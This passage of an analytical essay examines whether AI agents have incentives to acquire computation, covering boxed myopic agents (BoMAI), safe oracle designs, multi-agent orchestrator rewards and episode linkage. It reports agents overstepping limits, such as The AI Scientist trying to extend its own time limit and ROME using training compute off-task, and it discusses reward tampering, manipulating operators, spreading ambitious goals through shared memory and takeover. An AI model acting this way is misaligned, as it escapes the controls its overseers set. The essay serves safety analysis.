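A cap on the model's text would not limit its computation if the model could start other programs or change the cap. If later events could raise its reward, the model could gain by arranging those events. If episodes were linked, it could gather resources in one and use them in the next. As long as none of this is possible, it makes little practical difference whether long reasoning is a habit, a way of using compute or a way of acquiring it, because in each case the model uses at most one response window.

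### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proved a strict version of this argument in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to open the door, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step earns 0. A time limit also ends the episode. The agent chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode only.

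Suppose a larger computer would help this agent settle the Riemann hypothesis. The agent could persuade the operator to build one, but the operator would have to open the door first, which would end the episode. The computer would come too late to earn the agent any reward. Money, allies and control of the power grid would also come too late, so the agent has no reason to pursue them.

This reasoning has two gaps. The agent has to learn how its world works, and it might wrongly conclude that outside events can change its reward. The computer also stores the reward in memory, which somebody could alter later. The agent might therefore consider two descriptions of its reward, either as the number the operator typed or as the number the memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both descriptions fit everything the agent has observed. But if the agent relied on the second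 description, it would have a reason to trick the operator into changing the stored number after leaving the room.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour descriptions that need little memory to work out what happens during an episode. Before any evidence comes in, each description gets a weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of memory cells that the description may use for events during the episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. A description in which outside events affect the reward has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more cells. If it needs 20 more and β is 0.5, it starts with about a millionth of the weight.

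Evidence could still favour a wrong description by luck. But if the true description starts with c times the combined weight of all the descriptions that need more memory, the probability that those descriptions overtake it infinitely often is below 1/c. Lowering β can make c arbitrarily large. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually settles permanently on descriptions in which nothing it causes outside the room affects its reward.

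The agent can still become capable. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and another theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while consulting the mentor less and less.

Both results assume that the true description of the world is among those the agent considers. Guaranteeing this requires the agent to consider so many possible worlds that the algorithm is impossible to run in practice. The safety result also assumes that any accurate description in which outside events matter needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues cite a public leaderboard for game-playing programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments. This fits the assumption but is weak support for a claim about an agent that models the whole world.

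The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument about the time before then. They expect the agent to learn that an open door ends its rewards, and to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there.

The BoMAI paper states that "Any power BoMAI would seek is bounded in scope to within the box". This bound still lets the agent use every processor in the room, and nothing in the theorem discourages it from doing so. A response window similarly limits how many tokens a model can use but gives it no reason to use fewer.

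A model sealed off from the outside world can affect it only through its human operator. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, that has nothing to gain from manipulating the people who read its answers. In the first design, software occasionally hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true result and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads its answer, so it would earn nothing by persuading readers to buy more computers. The second oracle can choose only from a list of safe answers. Its reward must cover only its next answer, because an oracle that aimed for reward over many answers could combine safe ones into a dangerous message.

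These agents are hypothetical, so their designers can stipulate that their goals end with the episode. But developers of language models choose only the reward, not the goal the model learns. A model rewarded for right answers could learn to aim for a right answer now, or for right answers in general, including those in later conversations. The two aims lead to the same behaviour as long as every episode is separate, and the difference matters only once one of the four conditions fails.

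### Other models and other machines

Once developers give a model tools, it can use computation beyond generating its own text. An agent that can run code can start a calculation lasting hours with a command of a dozen tokens. Some agents can also call other models. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of this ability, defines an agent swarm as a system in which one model, the orchestrator, creates other agents, gives them tasks and combines their results. The orchestrator decides how many agents to create as it works.

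If only correctness earns reward, extra agents, like extra tokens, carry no penalty. Suppose each agent independently has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem, and the orchestrator can recognise a right solution. Ten agents then succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, and 100 agents succeed almost every time. Training on correctness alone would favour 100 agents over ten, although most of them would repeat the work of others. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.01 per agent, the best number is 14.

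Some developers extend the length penalty from a model's own tokens to the work it delegates. *E³-Orch* (2026), for example, trains an orchestrator to improve the system's performance and write complete, workable plans while keeping resource use low during execution.

Moonshot AI rewarded the opposite when it trained Kimi K2.5. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the company trained an orchestrator that can start up to 100 subagents, using the reward

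r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

Here r_perf rewards task performance, r_parallel rewards working in parallel, and r_finish rewards finishing. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two extra terms. Moonshot AI gradually reduced both weights during training and also used a measure that separates real parallel progress from padding. The next version, Kimi K2.6, can run up to 300 subagents.

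The parallel term directly rewarded a model for using computation beyond what it needed to generate its own text. Moonshot AI chose this reward, so a habit of starting many agents would not be evidence of a drive that develops on its own. But an orchestrator trained this way has practised getting computation from outside its own chain of thought, which a model trained on single answers never does. Moonshot AI has not published the full algorithm, so outsiders can't tell how much the parallel term changed the number of agents.

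*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on the agent model ROME from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the model using computing capacity during training for purposes that were not part of any task.

### Limits and rewards that the agent can influence

The software that serves a model limits the length of its text, and the model can't change that limit. But an agent that writes and runs programs may work in the same environment where its time limit is set. According to a 2024 summary on Slashdot, Sakana AI found that its automated research system, The AI Scientist, had tried to extend its own time limit.

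A reward for correctness alone can reinforce such behaviour. Suppose an agent completes a programming task 30 per cent of the time within a one-hour limit, and 60 per cent of the time if it first changes the limit to two hours. If the checker only tests the finished program, attempts that change the limit receive twice the reward on average. Training then makes changing the limit more common, just as it made the long style of answer more common.

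The sealed room avoids this problem because opening the door ends the rewards. Developers could do something similar by giving zero reward to any attempt in which the agent changes its own limits. That works only if their software detects the change, so keeping the timer in a separate program the agent can't alter is safer.

The reward can also come to depend on how people respond to the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an oracle that predicts which company's shares will do best over the next week. People act on the prediction before the oracle is rewarded at the end of the week, so it can get a higher reward by naming a company whose price will rise because of the prediction. In their small simulation of how public predictions affect profit, a company that would have made 6 without a public prediction made 7.8 after a prediction of 6 was published.

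A maths problem with a fixed answer doesn't have this weakness, because nothing anyone does later will change whether 2,318 is correct. Many tasks developers want agents to do are different. If an agent's reward depends on a company's profit after a month, or on the success of a research project, acquiring more computing power before the result is known could raise the reward. Such an episode lasts until the result is known, even if the agent finishes writing on the first day.

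Using a language model as the judge causes a smaller problem. Tang and colleagues began training Ring-Zero with fixed rules for matching answers, then switched to another language model when the problems became harder and their answers could take several valid forms. A judge can make mistakes, so a model might earn reward for an answer that only looks right. Cohen and colleagues raise the same concern about their human operator. A model could therefore waste tokens on making its answer convincing, but those tokens would still be inside the response window.

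### Links between one episode and the next

Training on separate problems does little to reinforce behaviour that helps a model in later episodes. Suppose the model can save a note to read in later episodes. Writing the note uses tokens and lowers its chance of a right answer from 50 to 45 per cent, but raises the chance in the next episode from 50 to 70, so writing notes produces more right answers overall. But in the recipe described for the sum of multiples, the software compares each answer only with others to the same question. In the first episode, answers with a note do worse than those without, so training discourages notes. In the next episode, the note helps all the answers equally, and subtracting the group's average removes that benefit from the training signal.

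Compute use can spread across episodes if developers reward a series of them together, as they might when training an agent to work on one project for weeks. The whole series then acts as a single episode, so resources gathered early can earn reward later.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a related distinction between gathering resources within a task and gaining long-term power. Gathering resources during a programming task can help cause the reward, so training can reinforce it directly. Long-term power comes only after training has shaped the model and developers have deployed it, so it can't cause the reward, and training can't directly teach a model to pursue it. A model that already had that goal might still score well, though.

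Episodes can also influence each other without any reward for it. The same essay describes a memory store that every running copy of a model can read and write. Some entries may spread from copy to copy, which can change the whole system's behaviour while the network stays the same. For example, an agent might record that its tests passed after it moved to a larger machine. Later copies that read this note might ask for the larger machine at the start of every task, even though none of them has a goal beyond its own task.

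Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a model that aims only at reward in the current episode is safer in several ways than one with long-term goals. Developers can satisfy it with few resources, and it has little reason to cooperate with other copies of itself. One copy would report another's misconduct if doing so earned it reward.

However, the essay argues that this arrangement may not last. One copy might acquire a more ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because somebody gave it an ambitious task. It could then pass the goal on through shared memory, shared context or training that continues after release. The essay's example of this kind of spread is a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, but a strange self-description spreads much more easily than a plan to gather resources. The essay describes its analysis as speculative.

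It also warns that a very capable AI might seize control just to secure its reward in one episode, much as Bostrom's agent gathers the means to recount its 32 paperclips. A takeover would be hard in an episode of a few actions, so the danger grows as episodes become longer and agents can do more in each one.

### When developers raise the limit

Developers can change a model's limit even if the model can't, and longer answers often give them a reason to. Tang and colleagues doubled Ring-Zero's response window four times in the first stage of training. After the second stage, they tested the model with a technique that lets it handle longer texts, which seems to have doubled the window again, to 128,000 tokens. Its scores rose on all seven maths tests, by 0.6 to 3.7 points.

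In a sense, the model's behaviour has obtained more computation here, because people noticed that the model gave better answers when it had more room to reason, and they gave it more. Similarly, if one variety of wheat yields much more grain when it is fertilised, farmers will buy more fertiliser for it, but nobody would say that the wheat was seeking fertiliser.

The model would seek computation through people only if something rewarded it for their decisions, and the training update doesn't. When a model answers a question under a 4,000-token limit, software scores the answer immediately, so the developers' later decision to allow 8,000 tokens can't change that score. If two styles of answer are right equally often, but only one would lead developers to raise the limit, training treats them the same. A model that showed it needed more tokens by hitting the limit would usually lose its reward.

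Developers also test models on tasks outside training to decide which to release and which to train further. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats these decisions as another kind of selection, separate from reward. If developers give models a large token budget in these tests, they will tend to keep the ones that use it well. Over several generations, this could produce models that benefit more and more from extra computation, which would give people more reason to supply it. But the developers would be selecting for good use of computation, not skill at persuading people to provide it.

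Training could reward skill at getting computation from people if they granted it during the episode. Suppose an agent can ask a supervisor for more computing time before it submits its answer. If persuasive requests get more time, and more time leads to more right answers, the reward will reinforce persuasive requests, including exaggerated ones. Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles avoid this, one because it earns nothing when people read its answer, and the other because it can't write a request.

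### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

People may grant AI agents a great deal of computation for a single problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can develop unlimited speed in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem used about 130 billion output tokens.

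OpenAI's staff decided how much computation the agents got. They first assigned agents to all the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous questions in mathematics, and to some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a question related to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems.

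The success on the Euler equations therefore led to more computation for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI describes this as a choice by its staff and doesn't report that any agent asked for more. The agents could run code and send messages within their groups, so they had resources beyond their own text, and their episodes were not separate. Their internet access was limited to a stored copy, and OpenAI says that it monitored and isolated them throughout.

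According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI used a different, unreleased model, and its own costs may have been higher or lower.

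Because a cap applies to each request separately, 10,000 agents capped at 64,000 tokens could still write 130 billion tokens by making about 200 requests each. In general,

total tokens = tokens per request × requests per agent × number of agents

and a response window limits only the first factor. To limit the total, someone also has to limit how many requests each agent makes and how many agents there are.

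Token use can also add up in ordinary use, without agents. A service that answers a billion questions a day and writes 300 unnecessary tokens for each wastes 300 billion tokens a day, as many as OpenAI's agents used on all their problems together. Each of those answers could meet all four conditions.
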